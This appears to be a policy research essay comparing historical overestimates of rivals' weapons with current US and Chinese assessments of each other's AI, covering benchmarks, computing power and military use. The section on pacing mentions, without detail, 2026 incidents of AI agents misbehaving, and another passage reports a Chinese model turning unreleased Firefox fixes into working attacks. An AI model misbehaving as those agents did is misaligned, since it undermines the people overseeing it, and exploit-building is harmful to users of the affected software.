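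Ukraine's interception rates have varied widely since then. In June 2026, Geekweek Interia's *NATO dotrzymało słowa, Ukraina strąciła wszystkie superpociski Rosji* reported that Ukraine had stopped every missile over Kyiv, including Zircons. The following month, the Ukrainian air force said it had stopped none of the ballistic missiles in one attack, according to Euronews' *Air force* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky put the rate at 60 percent for another attack on Kyiv, according to Militarnyi's *Zelensky*. From September to November 2026, Ukraine intercepted 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or 8 percent, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026), which implies that Russia fired about 325.

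The low interception rates do not show that Putin was right, because they combine hypersonic missiles with ordinary ballistic ones, and many of the ordinary ones must have got through too. Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) notes that defenders have only minutes or seconds to react to any ballistic missile. Ukraine also has few of the Patriot interceptors it needs, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Are Russian Ballistic Missiles So Hard for Ukraine to Stop?*. A missile that a Patriot could have hit can therefore get through because the defender has run out of interceptors.

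Almost all of these numbers come from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons to overstate interception rates to reassure the public, and to understate them to strengthen the case for more interceptors. Russian state media also use the Ukrainian figures when they suit Moscow. In August 2026, Sputnik's *Ukraine Fails to Shoot Down Single Ballistic, Hypersonic Missile Last Night* (2026) repeated one night's count of zero. The Pentagon confirmed the first Kinzhal interception, so it is more certain than most later claims.

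Other wars provide less evidence. Iran said it fired its "hypersonic" Fattah-1 at Israel in June 2025, but that weapon is a ballistic missile with a maneuverable warhead. None of these cases can show how well a long-range glider like Avangard would work.

### What the United States spent

The Pentagon's budget requests for hypersonic weapons more than doubled between 2021 and 2025, then fell. The 2021 figure comes from Tracy and Wright, the 2022 to 2024 figures from Sayler's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2024), and the later figures from the Congressional Research Service.

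| Fiscal year | Request for hypersonic weapons |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $3.2 billion |
| 2022 | $3.8 billion |
| 2023 | $4.7 billion |
| 2024 | No separate figure |
| 2025 | $6.9 billion |
| 2026 | $3.9 billion |
| 2027 | No total given |

The Pentagon asked for much less money to defend against these weapons, about $180 million to $230 million a year from 2023 to 2026. It has been developing satellites to track them and an interceptor to hit gliders before they dive. In the defense law for 2024, Congress ordered the Missile Defense Agency to have the interceptor ready by the end of 2029, but the agency's next budget still gave a date of 2035. In 2025 Congress provided $247 million to bring the date forward to 2032.

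Congress treated hypersonic weapons as a race. Griffin had said in March 2018 that China had carried out 20 times as many hypersonic tests as the United States. The defense law for 2019 sped up the American programs and required the Pentagon to compare American spending, research, test sites and deployment dates with those of its rivals. Such a comparison shows who is ahead, but not whether the United States needs the same weapons. As of August 2025, the Pentagon had not set up a permanent program to buy any hypersonic weapons, which suggests it may not have decided what they were for.

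The United States also had a harder engineering task. Russian and Chinese gliders can carry nuclear warheads, while American ones are meant to carry conventional explosives. The physicist James Acton has estimated that a nuclear glider could be 10 or even 100 times less accurate than a conventional one and still be effective. The later American deployment date therefore did not prove that American technology was worse.

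The U.S. programs still progressed slowly. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional report examines hypersonic weapons development and strategic implications*, the Air Force's ARRW missile failed several tests, and the Navy canceled a hypersonic anti-ship missile because of its cost. In January 2025 the Pentagon's testing office said it had too little data to judge whether the Army's and Navy's missiles would work in combat.

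Tracy and Wright blame Pentagon officials for the false beliefs about speed and visibility. They argue that the officials chose misleading comparisons to win money from legislators, who rarely had the expertise to check them. The physics shows that the comparisons were misleading but not why officials made them, and some officials may have believed what they said.

False beliefs probably affected the speed of the American effort more than its direction. The United States had worked on gliders since the early 2000s because it wanted to hit distant targets quickly without using nuclear missiles. Russia and China also had real hypersonic weapons, whereas most of the Soviet missiles that Americans feared during the missile gap did not exist. China had tested its DF-ZF glider at least nine times and reportedly put it into service in 2020. Even a well-informed Congress might have paid for more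 research in response.

### Which fears were justified?

It was an overestimate to claim that gliders would halve the flight time from Russia, escape American satellites and defeat every defense. American officials already had good reason to doubt the first two claims when they made them, since the HTV-2 had flown in 2010 and 2011 and its heat and drag followed from known physics. The evidence that Kinzhal was not invulnerable came later, in 2023.

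Modly overestimated the weapons' importance when he called them an "existential threat". Russia could already destroy American cities with ballistic missiles, because the United States could not stop a large number of them. The missile that carries Avangard can hold six ordinary nuclear warheads but reportedly carries only one Avangard, so Russia gives up warheads to deploy it. China's orbital test also mattered less than the comparison with Sputnik suggested, because Chinese missiles could already reach the United States.

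The fears about regional wars were better founded. A conventional glider could threaten an American base or ship in the western Pacific, where defenders would depend on radar and a limited number of short-range interceptors. The United States was also right that Russia and China had fielded gliders first. But a ballistic missile with a maneuverable warhead could pose much of the same threat, so the danger came more from large numbers of accurate missiles than from hypersonic gliding.

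## What do other false alarms show, including two about computers?

Fears of Soviet missiles, American missile defenses and hypersonic gliders led mainly to new weapons and research. Other overestimates contributed to the abandonment of an ally in 1938 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Two more overestimates concerned computers and led mainly to studies and research funding.

### The German atomic bomb

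German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could be split, and the physicist Werner Heisenberg stayed in Germany when many of his colleagues fled. Albert Einstein, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard therefore had reason to fear that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. They did not know that Germany had decided against a crash program in 1942. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, it did so because a bomb would take years and the country needed the raw materials and workers for other weapons. Its physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

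The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of American economic output in 1944. That November, American investigators following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterward because he thought it no longer had a purpose. Almost everyone else stayed, and they tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

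Fear of a German bomb is thus a much better explanation for why scientists urged the United States to start its bomb project than for why the government finished it. By late 1944 the government also had a war with Japan to win and a huge investment to justify. The project did further harm because Soviet spies stole its secrets, which helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner.

### The air scare of 1938

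In 1937 British planners estimated that a German bombing campaign lasting 60 days could kill 600,000 people. German air attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians in all of the Second World War. On September 24, 1938, after flying home from a meeting with Hitler, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told his cabinet that he had looked down at London and imagined a German bomber on the same course. Six days later, at Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland.

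The German air force was not ready for such a campaign. Its bombers would have had to fly from Germany, because it did not yet hold airfields in France or the Low Countries. That same month one of its generals, Hellmuth Felmy, reported that the air force could not win a decisive air war against Britain with the forces it had.

German officers encouraged French fears. When General Joseph Vuillemin, the head of the French air force, visited in August 1938, they showed him a fast new fighter and talked as if it were already in mass production, though only a few prototypes existed. Vuillemin warned his government that in a war the French air force would last about two weeks. He overestimated the Germans, but he was right that most French aircraft were out of date.

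Chamberlain had other reasons to avoid war in 1938. Britain could send only two divisions to the continent, and few British voters wanted to fight over Czechoslovakia. Fear of bombers also did Britain some good, because it led the government to pay for the radar stations and fighters that helped defeat the German air force in 1940. But Germany also used the extra year before the war, and in March 1939 it seized the rest of Czechoslovakia, including its tanks and arms factories.

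### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if no one stopped it. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. Their inspectors searched the country and found no stockpiles. Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and secretly destroyed most of its chemical weapons that year, leaving few records to prove it.

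*Regime Strategic Intent*, the opening chapter of the report by Charles Duelfer, who led the inspectors in 2004, concludes that Saddam Hussein hoped to end United Nations sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons later. According to RFE/RL, Duelfer told senators that his team had found no written plan to rebuild them. Even so, American fears about Saddam's intentions had more basis than American beliefs about the weapons he possessed.

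Saddam helped to mislead his enemies because he wanted to seem better armed than he was. According to PBS (2004), he and his advisers believed that chemical weapons had helped Iraq in its 1980–1988 war with Iran. Duelfer's inspectors concluded that he left others unsure whether Iraq had such weapons mainly to deter Iran. Until late 2002 many of his own senior officers didn't know either, so one of them could have given an American spy an honest but wrong answer.

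Saddam therefore needed Washington to believe that he had no forbidden weapons and Tehran to suspect that he did. He let UN inspectors return in November 2002, but by then American officials tended to take a failure to find weapons as proof that Iraq was hiding them. Still, the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, and Energy Department specialists thought that the aluminum tubes the CIA considered parts for enriching uranium were better suited to rockets.

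It is hard to say whether the United States would have invaded without the error. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush was less willing to tolerate him. But Bush would have found it much harder to win over Congress and the British government without the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The invasion and the fighting that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians and almost 4,500 American troops.

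### The cybernetics scare

In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed cybernetics, a science of control and communication in animals and machines. The Soviet press attacked it as a pseudoscience while Stalin was alive. After his death Soviet scientists embraced it and used the name for almost any work with computers or mathematical models. Some of them wanted to link regional computer centers into a network that would help plan the entire economy. In 1961 the Communist Party included cybernetics in its new program, and newspapers began calling computers "machines of communism."

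The historian Slava Gerovitch describes the American reaction to Soviet cybernetics in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). The CIA set up a branch to study the subject. On October 15, 1962, John Ford, who led this work, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other officials at McNamara's house, until news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Five days later, during the missile crisis, the White House adviser Arthur Schlesinger Jr. wrote that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be running whole groups of Soviet industries. He warned that "we are finished" if the United States went on neglecting cybernetics.

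CIA analysts soon made more specific claims. In 1964 they reported that Soviet architects were designing the network's headquarters for a site already chosen in Moscow. In 1965 they expected the Soviet Union to connect the computer centers within each region by 1967, and in 1966 they counted 350 centers that might join the network.

In reality, the Moscow institute behind the idea had a few crowded rooms and no computer until 1967. Its first computer was slow and unreliable, and the staff installed it in a high school because they had no building for it. The institute's first network connected only two computers. Officials throughout the Soviet bureaucracy resisted the plan because it threatened their power. The Defense Ministry, which was building its own network, refused to share it.

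The analysts had mistaken the hopes of Soviet scientists for the policy of the Soviet government. They could read what the scientists published, but they knew much less about the bureaucratic resistance that was stopping the project.

President John F. Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare what the two countries were doing. Wiesner's panel included the economist Kenneth Arrow, who thought Soviet work on computerized planning went no further than what American corporations were already doing. He added that Soviet officials collected vast amounts of economic data but nobody had worked out how to use it. Herbert Simon, a leading artificial intelligence researcher who was also involved, later recalled that the panel had dismissed the CIA's document as "a fairy story," although a frightening report could have brought his field years of funding. In 1964 Wiesner went to the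 Soviet Union to see for himself, and the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

The panel stopped its work after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, but the CIA kept issuing warnings for at least three more years. Gerovitch points out that American research on artificial intelligence got much more money from 1963 onward. The money came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), whose computing office later paid for the forerunner of the internet. The scare may have helped increase this funding, but ARPA had opened the office in 1962, before Kennedy asked for the study, and its first director, J. C. R. Licklider, had been interested in connecting people and computers for years. The scare may even have hurt research called cybernetics, because Americans now associated the word with communism.

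### Japan's Fifth Generation

Twenty years later, many Americans feared that Japan, an ally, would overtake them in artificial intelligence. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation Computer Project to develop machines that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge. Its engineers planned to run many processors in parallel and program them in a language based on Prolog, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows.

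Edward Feigenbaum was an American pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States would fall behind unless it made a similar effort. He told Congress that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable."

People had good reasons for doubt at the time. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that Japan would build the parallel machines. He did not expect Japan to give the machines common sense within ten years, because that required discoveries nobody could schedule. When he visited the project, he asked who was working on common sense and learned that no one was. The project then had about 40 engineers on three-year loans from Japanese companies.

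McCarthy was right on both counts. The engineers built five models of their parallel machine, one with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. The project cost about ¥54 billion over 11 years, or $417 million by the conversion in Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). But it missed many of its goals and produced little that Japan's computer industry wanted, according to a 1992 New York Times article that Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The industry had moved in another direction while the project kept to its 1982 course.

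Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the project was basic research and never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. If they are right, Americans misjudged its purpose as well as its prospects. The project also trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

Reasoning machines arrived decades later, mainly through neural networks that learn from huge amounts of data. Feigenbaum was wrong about the date, the method and the country most likely to succeed. Americans who worried about Japanese computer chips had a stronger case, because Japanese companies captured the market for the kind of logic chip that American supercomputer makers preferred.

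### What the fear of Japan paid for

In October 1983 DARPA published *Strategic Computing*, a plan for computers that could see, understand speech and reason. It estimated the cost at about $600 million over five years and proposed three military uses: a vehicle that drove itself, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help an aircraft carrier group manage a battle. To show why the military needed more adaptable machines, the plan describes four aircraft that approached a radar together and then turned in different directions. The radar lost all four, and programmers took several days to correct the fault.

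DARPA's leaders did not share the fear of Japan that helped them get the money. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002), a history of the program, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, and Robert Kahn, who conceived the program, came back from a visit to Japan convinced that the Japanese were far behind in artificial intelligence and going in the wrong direction. Congress was more alarmed. In April 1983 a senior House staff member complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and recommended spending much more than the $50 million he had requested for the first year. Cooper later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies."

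Roland gives three other causes of the program: computer scientists' belief that the technology was ready, Reagan's military buildup, and the partnership between Cooper and Kahn. DARPA might well have started something similar without the Japanese project, though probably with less money.

By 1993 DARPA had spent just over $1 billion. It had canceled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant, and it never achieved the general machine intelligence it had promised. But the Navy adopted two planning systems, and by 1989 a speech program could recognize a thousand words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy. In 1990 the military used a planning program called DART to move an Army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. DART did in hours what had taken planners days or weeks, and its admirers said it had repaid everything DARPA spent on artificial intelligence during those years. DARPA's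 funding also helped make parallel computers practical, although they remained hard to program.

American companies responded too. In January 1983 a group formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation to share research. By 1985 it had 21 members and an annual budget of nearly $70 million. In 1984 Congress made such cooperation less risky by reducing the damages joint ventures could face under antitrust law.

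Britain's Alvey program had £350 million for five years, £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry. A speaker in the House of Commons called it probably the country's biggest research program since the jet engine, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament. The committee behind the program wanted the government to pay 90 percent of the cost of some projects. Ministers refused to pay more than half for work done by companies, fearing that the program would otherwise lose touch with industry's needs (Hansard, 1983).

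The European Community's ESPRIT program was larger, with a proposed cost of about £850 million. CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988* lists the program's goals as basic technology for European companies, cooperation among them and common standards. ESPRIT's first phase supported 3,000 researchers on 200 projects, according to The Scientist's *Esprit Funds 2nd Phase of Work*.

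These programs changed how Europeans did research. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, recalls that European companies and universities previously had little contact within their own countries and almost none across borders. He credits the Japanese project with changing this. His own university gained partners through the new programs, so he had reason to think well of them, but The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* gives a similar account of Britain. Japan's project was only one of the causes, since European officials had begun planning joint research with the largest electronics companies around 1980, before Japan announced it.

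The programs did less to improve Europe's position in the computer market. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought control of ICL, Britain's leading computer maker.

### Estimates that were too low

On July 1, 1949, the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could not have an atomic bomb before mid-1950 and would most likely get one in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. The CIA repeated its estimate on September 20, three days before President Harry Truman announced the test. Its analysts had underestimated how much Soviet spies had learned and how quickly Soviet industry could obtain uranium. The surprise helped persuade Truman to order work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, so underestimating a rival can also lead to a buildup once a government discovers its mistake.

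Western governments took much longer to discover the size of the Soviet biological weapons program. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, then built a secret program with tens of thousands of workers, many of them in an organization that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. The program's scale became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its leading scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

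While Washington underestimated this program, some of the people in it overestimated what the United States was doing. Ken Alibek, who helped run the program and left for the United States in 1992, said he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same work. The United States had ended its own program in 1969.

An underestimate can also make a later overestimate more likely. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear program had been far more advanced than American agencies realized. In 2002, analysts were determined not to miss such a program again.

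### Arms, retreat or war

| Case | Main source of error | Response | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German air force, 1938 | Extrapolation from a few old raids, German deception | Britain and France gave way, and Britain built up its air defenses | The bombing of 1940–41 |
| German atomic bomb, 1939–44 | Reasonable fears and very little intelligence | Manhattan Project | Captured papers |
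| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 (underestimate) | Ignorance of Soviet spying and uranium supplies | Hydrogen bomb program | The Soviet test |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Assumption of a crash program, Soviet bluff | More missiles, bombers on alert | Satellites and a spy |
| Soviet cybernetics, 1961–66 | Scientists' hopes mistaken for policy | An expert study, perhaps some research money | The experts' judgment and the lack of any network |
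| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s–80s (underestimate) | Soviet secrecy | Little until 1989 | Defectors |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Japanese ambitions and American advocates | American and European research programs | The project's results |
| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–87 | American claims, Soviet industry's interests | Soviet research, then cheap countermeasures | Soviet technical analysis |
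| Iraqi weapons, 2002–03 | Saddam's ambiguity, few sources, the earlier underestimate | Invasion | Searches after the invasion |
| Hypersonic weapons, from 2018 | Misleading comparisons with ballistic missiles | Higher American spending | Physics, then interceptions in Ukraine |

When states thought they had time and that attacking would be too dangerous, they mostly built weapons instead. During the missile gap, the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but a war could still have killed millions of Americans. Both countries also had companies and military services eager to build more weapons. The Manhattan Project differed because the United States was already fighting Germany, and scientists feared the bomb might decide the war.

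Britain had less time in 1938 because Hitler had set a deadline. Its leaders also feared the German air force as it was then, and their military advisers expected British air defenses to improve. Conceding therefore looked like a way to gain time.

In 2003 American leaders feared that Iraq might build a nuclear weapon if they waited, and they were confident that they could defeat its army quickly. They also believed that Iraq already had chemical weapons and attacked anyway, so overestimating a rival's present weapons does not always deter a stronger state. At about the same time, the United States negotiated with North Korea, which American agencies thought might already have one or two nuclear weapons and whose artillery could hit Seoul. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the expectation that fear of a rival's present strength favors caution and fear of its future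 strength favors an early attack.

The two computer scares differ mainly in what the experts did. Simon and his colleagues told the White House that the Soviet threat was imaginary, although their own field stood to gain from the scare. Cooper also thought Congress was overestimating its rival, but he encouraged the fear because it would help him get his budget.

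## How accurately do the United States and China judge each other's AI?

Americans who feared Soviet cybernetics or Japan's Fifth Generation computer project had no finished machine to test. Today anyone can download several of China's best AI models and compare them with American ones. It is harder to find out how much computing power China has, and even harder to find out what its armed forces can do with AI.

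### Models

Most comparisons cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as well to when the open-weight model's weights were released. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the lag was 64 days. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had been released. Quoting the lag on release day therefore makes China look closer than quoting it a month later.

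The gap also depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's separate index for hacking skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. The LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 tests and separates those with public data from those with private data.

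| Source | Test | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking skills | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

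Developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not, which probably helps explain why open-weight models do worse on private tests. An analyst who relies on public scores will tend to overestimate these models.

These figures are a fair guide to the gap between the two countries, since Chinese models came first among open-weight models in both Raschka's comparison and Barry's. They are not exact, because Amazon also releases open-weight models, some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, and laboratories may have better unreleased models.

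Most informed American estimates fall in or near this range. A contributor to The Cipher Brief put the gap at two to three months. The writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026.

Some claims went further. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (spring 2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but the best open-weight models were still months behind in 2026. An opinion article in the Daily Caller (2025) claimed that China was "winning" in the platforms of the AI era, but its examples included the shopping companies Shein and Temu, whose success is weak evidence about Chinese language models and even weaker evidence about Chinese weapons.

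### The surprise of DeepSeek

Before 2025, many Americans underestimated China's AI. The Information's *Why America's AI Dream Is Failing to Launch* describes American dominance as having looked almost unassailable in 2022, when China seemed to be struggling under export controls on chips. In May 2024, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said that the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China.

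OpenAI had just released GPT-4o, then one of the best American models. Schmidt had put the American lead at two or three years, but DeepSeek's V3 nearly equaled GPT-4o about seven months later, in December. V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 in a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on January 20, 2025. By Raschka's measure, it was 130 days behind. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment." A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. People who had followed DeepSeek's V3 had less reason to be surprised.

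The alarm then led some commentators to conclude, wrongly, that Chinese companies no longer needed many chips. They based this on DeepSeek's reported cost of about $5.6 million for V3's final training run, which left out earlier research and the cost of buying the chips. Americans had drawn a similarly exaggerated conclusion from Sputnik.

### Computing power

A country needs computing power to train and run AI models, so the amount it has limits how many AI agents it can put to work. Wang thinks the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one.

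Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, show how outsiders can use satellite photographs to estimate a data center's capacity. They studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. Because AI chips produce a lot of heat, Cottier and Bye could estimate how much power each building could supply to its computers from the type, size and number of its cooling units. The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings, but one zone has so few cooling towers that it probably holds no powerful AI chips. Anyone who only counted buildings would have overestimated the site's capacity, much as Air Force officers overestimated Soviet bomber production from the floor space of a factory.

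They left out that zone and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips the other buildings held. They estimate that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The true figure could plausibly be from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the highest would be only about 12 percent of Colossus 2.

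Estimates for China as a whole vary more. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published figures for the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. They count more than 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States. These totals make China look much closer to the United States in AI than it is, because they include data centers that do other work and because Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's.

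China's main problem is making enough good chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is especially short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

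Chinese companies also rent computers abroad, which a count of data centers in China would miss. ServerNews's *China Gets Around US Sanctions Through the Cloud* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the estimate for the Inner Mongolia site. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that the US government lacks the information to know how China uses its computing power, though it expresses hope that officials have a good secret estimate.

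Chinese models are closer to American ones than one would expect from these numbers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) attributes this partly to "adversarial distillation," in which Chinese developers gain unauthorized access to American models and train their own on the answers those models give. A developer that relies on this method will tend to stay behind the model it copies. An analyst who sees only similar test scores may overestimate how well China could do on its own.

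### What China's armed forces can do

For his CSET study of the obstacles Chinese defense experts see on their own side, Sam Bresnick read 130 journal articles and found 59 that discussed such obstacles. Authors affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wrote 20 of the 59. People in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12.

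Many of these experts thought that the PLA was behind the American military. Some of their worries would be familiar to American officials: securing networks against hackers, keeping communications working in heavy fighting, and building AI that soldiers can trust. Other problems may be more serious for China, including poor management of military data, a shortage of high-end sensors, and weak standards and testing. Several experts feared that untrustworthy AI could kill civilians, fire on friendly forces, or make a war spread.

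Bresnick published the study in June 2024 and acknowledged its limits. He chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they cannot show how common such doubts are in the PLA. Because open criticism can damage a career in China, he also treated recommendations for improvement as signs of weakness. However, people sometimes recommend improving things that already work. Censorship could have removed the harshest criticism, and many authors would not have known about secret systems.

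More recent American statements suggest faster progress. In December 2026 Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, said China had added AI over the past year "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" to the networks that connect its sensors and weapons, according to *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks* (Trevithick, 2026). Rounds has access to secret intelligence, so his surprise is some evidence that Americans had underestimated how fast the PLA would add AI. It doesn't show how well the networks would work in a war.

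It is also unclear how much authority Chinese commanders will give to AI. The PLA's newspaper has promised for years that machines will not replace them. Lim doubts that the PLA can keep this promise (*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, 2026).

The Cipher Brief argues that armed forces take years to absorb AI. If that is right, Americans have little reason to fear the PLA because of Kimi's test scores or to feel safe because their own models are ahead of Kimi.

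### How Chinese experts see American AI

Chinese military researchers fear that AI will help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 report by Chris Buckley of The New York Times on more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could shorten its nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less."

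This probably overestimates what the United States will be able to do in the near future. Software can sort warning data in seconds, but a president would still need time to understand the warning and decide what to do. The American armed forces also have trouble putting AI into service. But the researchers wrote only that the United States "could" do this, so they may have meant it as a worst case. China has good reason to make worst-case estimates, because it has about 620 nuclear warheads in total, while the United States has around 1,800 deployed.

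These studies are weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the Times that the risks are a serious concern there. But researchers who warn about American AI may also want money for their own projects, as Soviet weapons designers did when they warned about SDI.

eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (January 2026) described Chinese technology executives as tempering expectations that China would overtake the United States. They may have been partly arguing for more chips or subsidies, but the evidence on computing power supports their caution.

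### A new missile gap?

In 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, some Americans proposed "pacing," or deliberately slowing, the development of the most advanced AI. Opponents replied that this would let China win the race. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that these opponents misread China's capabilities. If he is right, the United States could reject a useful safety measure because it has overestimated China.

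Parrack supports a similar view with an argument about computing power. As AI takes over more work, a country with nine times the computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments at once and put more AI workers into its economy or armed forces. Parrack thinks this advantage matters more than a few months' lead in research, so pacing might slow the United States only slightly overall, or not at all. The argument could fail if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate, if export controls stopped working, or if the United States slowed down so much that it lost its lead by accident.

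The missile gap is a better comparison for computing power than for AI models. Most of the Soviet missiles that Americans feared in 1960 did not exist, whereas Chinese models do exist and are only months behind American ones. In computing power, the United States has a large lead, as it did in nuclear weapons in 1960, and talk of a close race can hide that lead. The nuclear lead did not last, so the size of the computing lead in 2026 does not show how long the United States could safely develop AI slowly.

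In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, Remler (2026) objects to judging Chinese AI by how far it trails American AI. He argues that a Chinese system that can conduct a cyberattack by itself threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better. He thinks policy that relies on rankings leads to "complacency when the U.S. lead grows and defeatism when the gap narrows."

Cybersecurity provides good evidence for this view. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test, published in October 2026, of the Chinese model GLM-5.3. The model analyzed security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Barry found this same model to be six to seven months behind in hacking skills.

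Remler and Vagle mostly answer different questions. A bank defending itself against GLM-5.3 gains nothing from knowing that an American model is better, but a government deciding whether to slow its own AI companies needs to know how far behind its rival is, because that affects how much it would give up by slowing them down. Knowing what Chinese models can do is also not enough to judge the PLA's use of AI. Remler points out that no Chinese company could refuse to help the government, but accepts that practical difficulties slow the military's use of commercial AI.

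### Who gains from the race story?

American companies have used the idea of a close race to argue for very different policies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is close behind. Anthropic recommends tighter controls on computing power and action against distillation, both of which would hold back its Chinese competitors. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the United States could lose the race if AI companies were not free to train models on copyrighted work. That November Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wanted permission to sell more chips in China. He told the Financial Times that China was going to win, but softened the remark soon afterward.

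These companies may believe what they say, and government officials had their own reasons to worry about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites WIRED reporting that traces the October 2022 export controls to several people with ties to CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked for a national commission on AI. Their careers show how a small group can bring an idea into government. They are weaker evidence that industry got the policy it wanted, because Nvidia lost sales under the controls.

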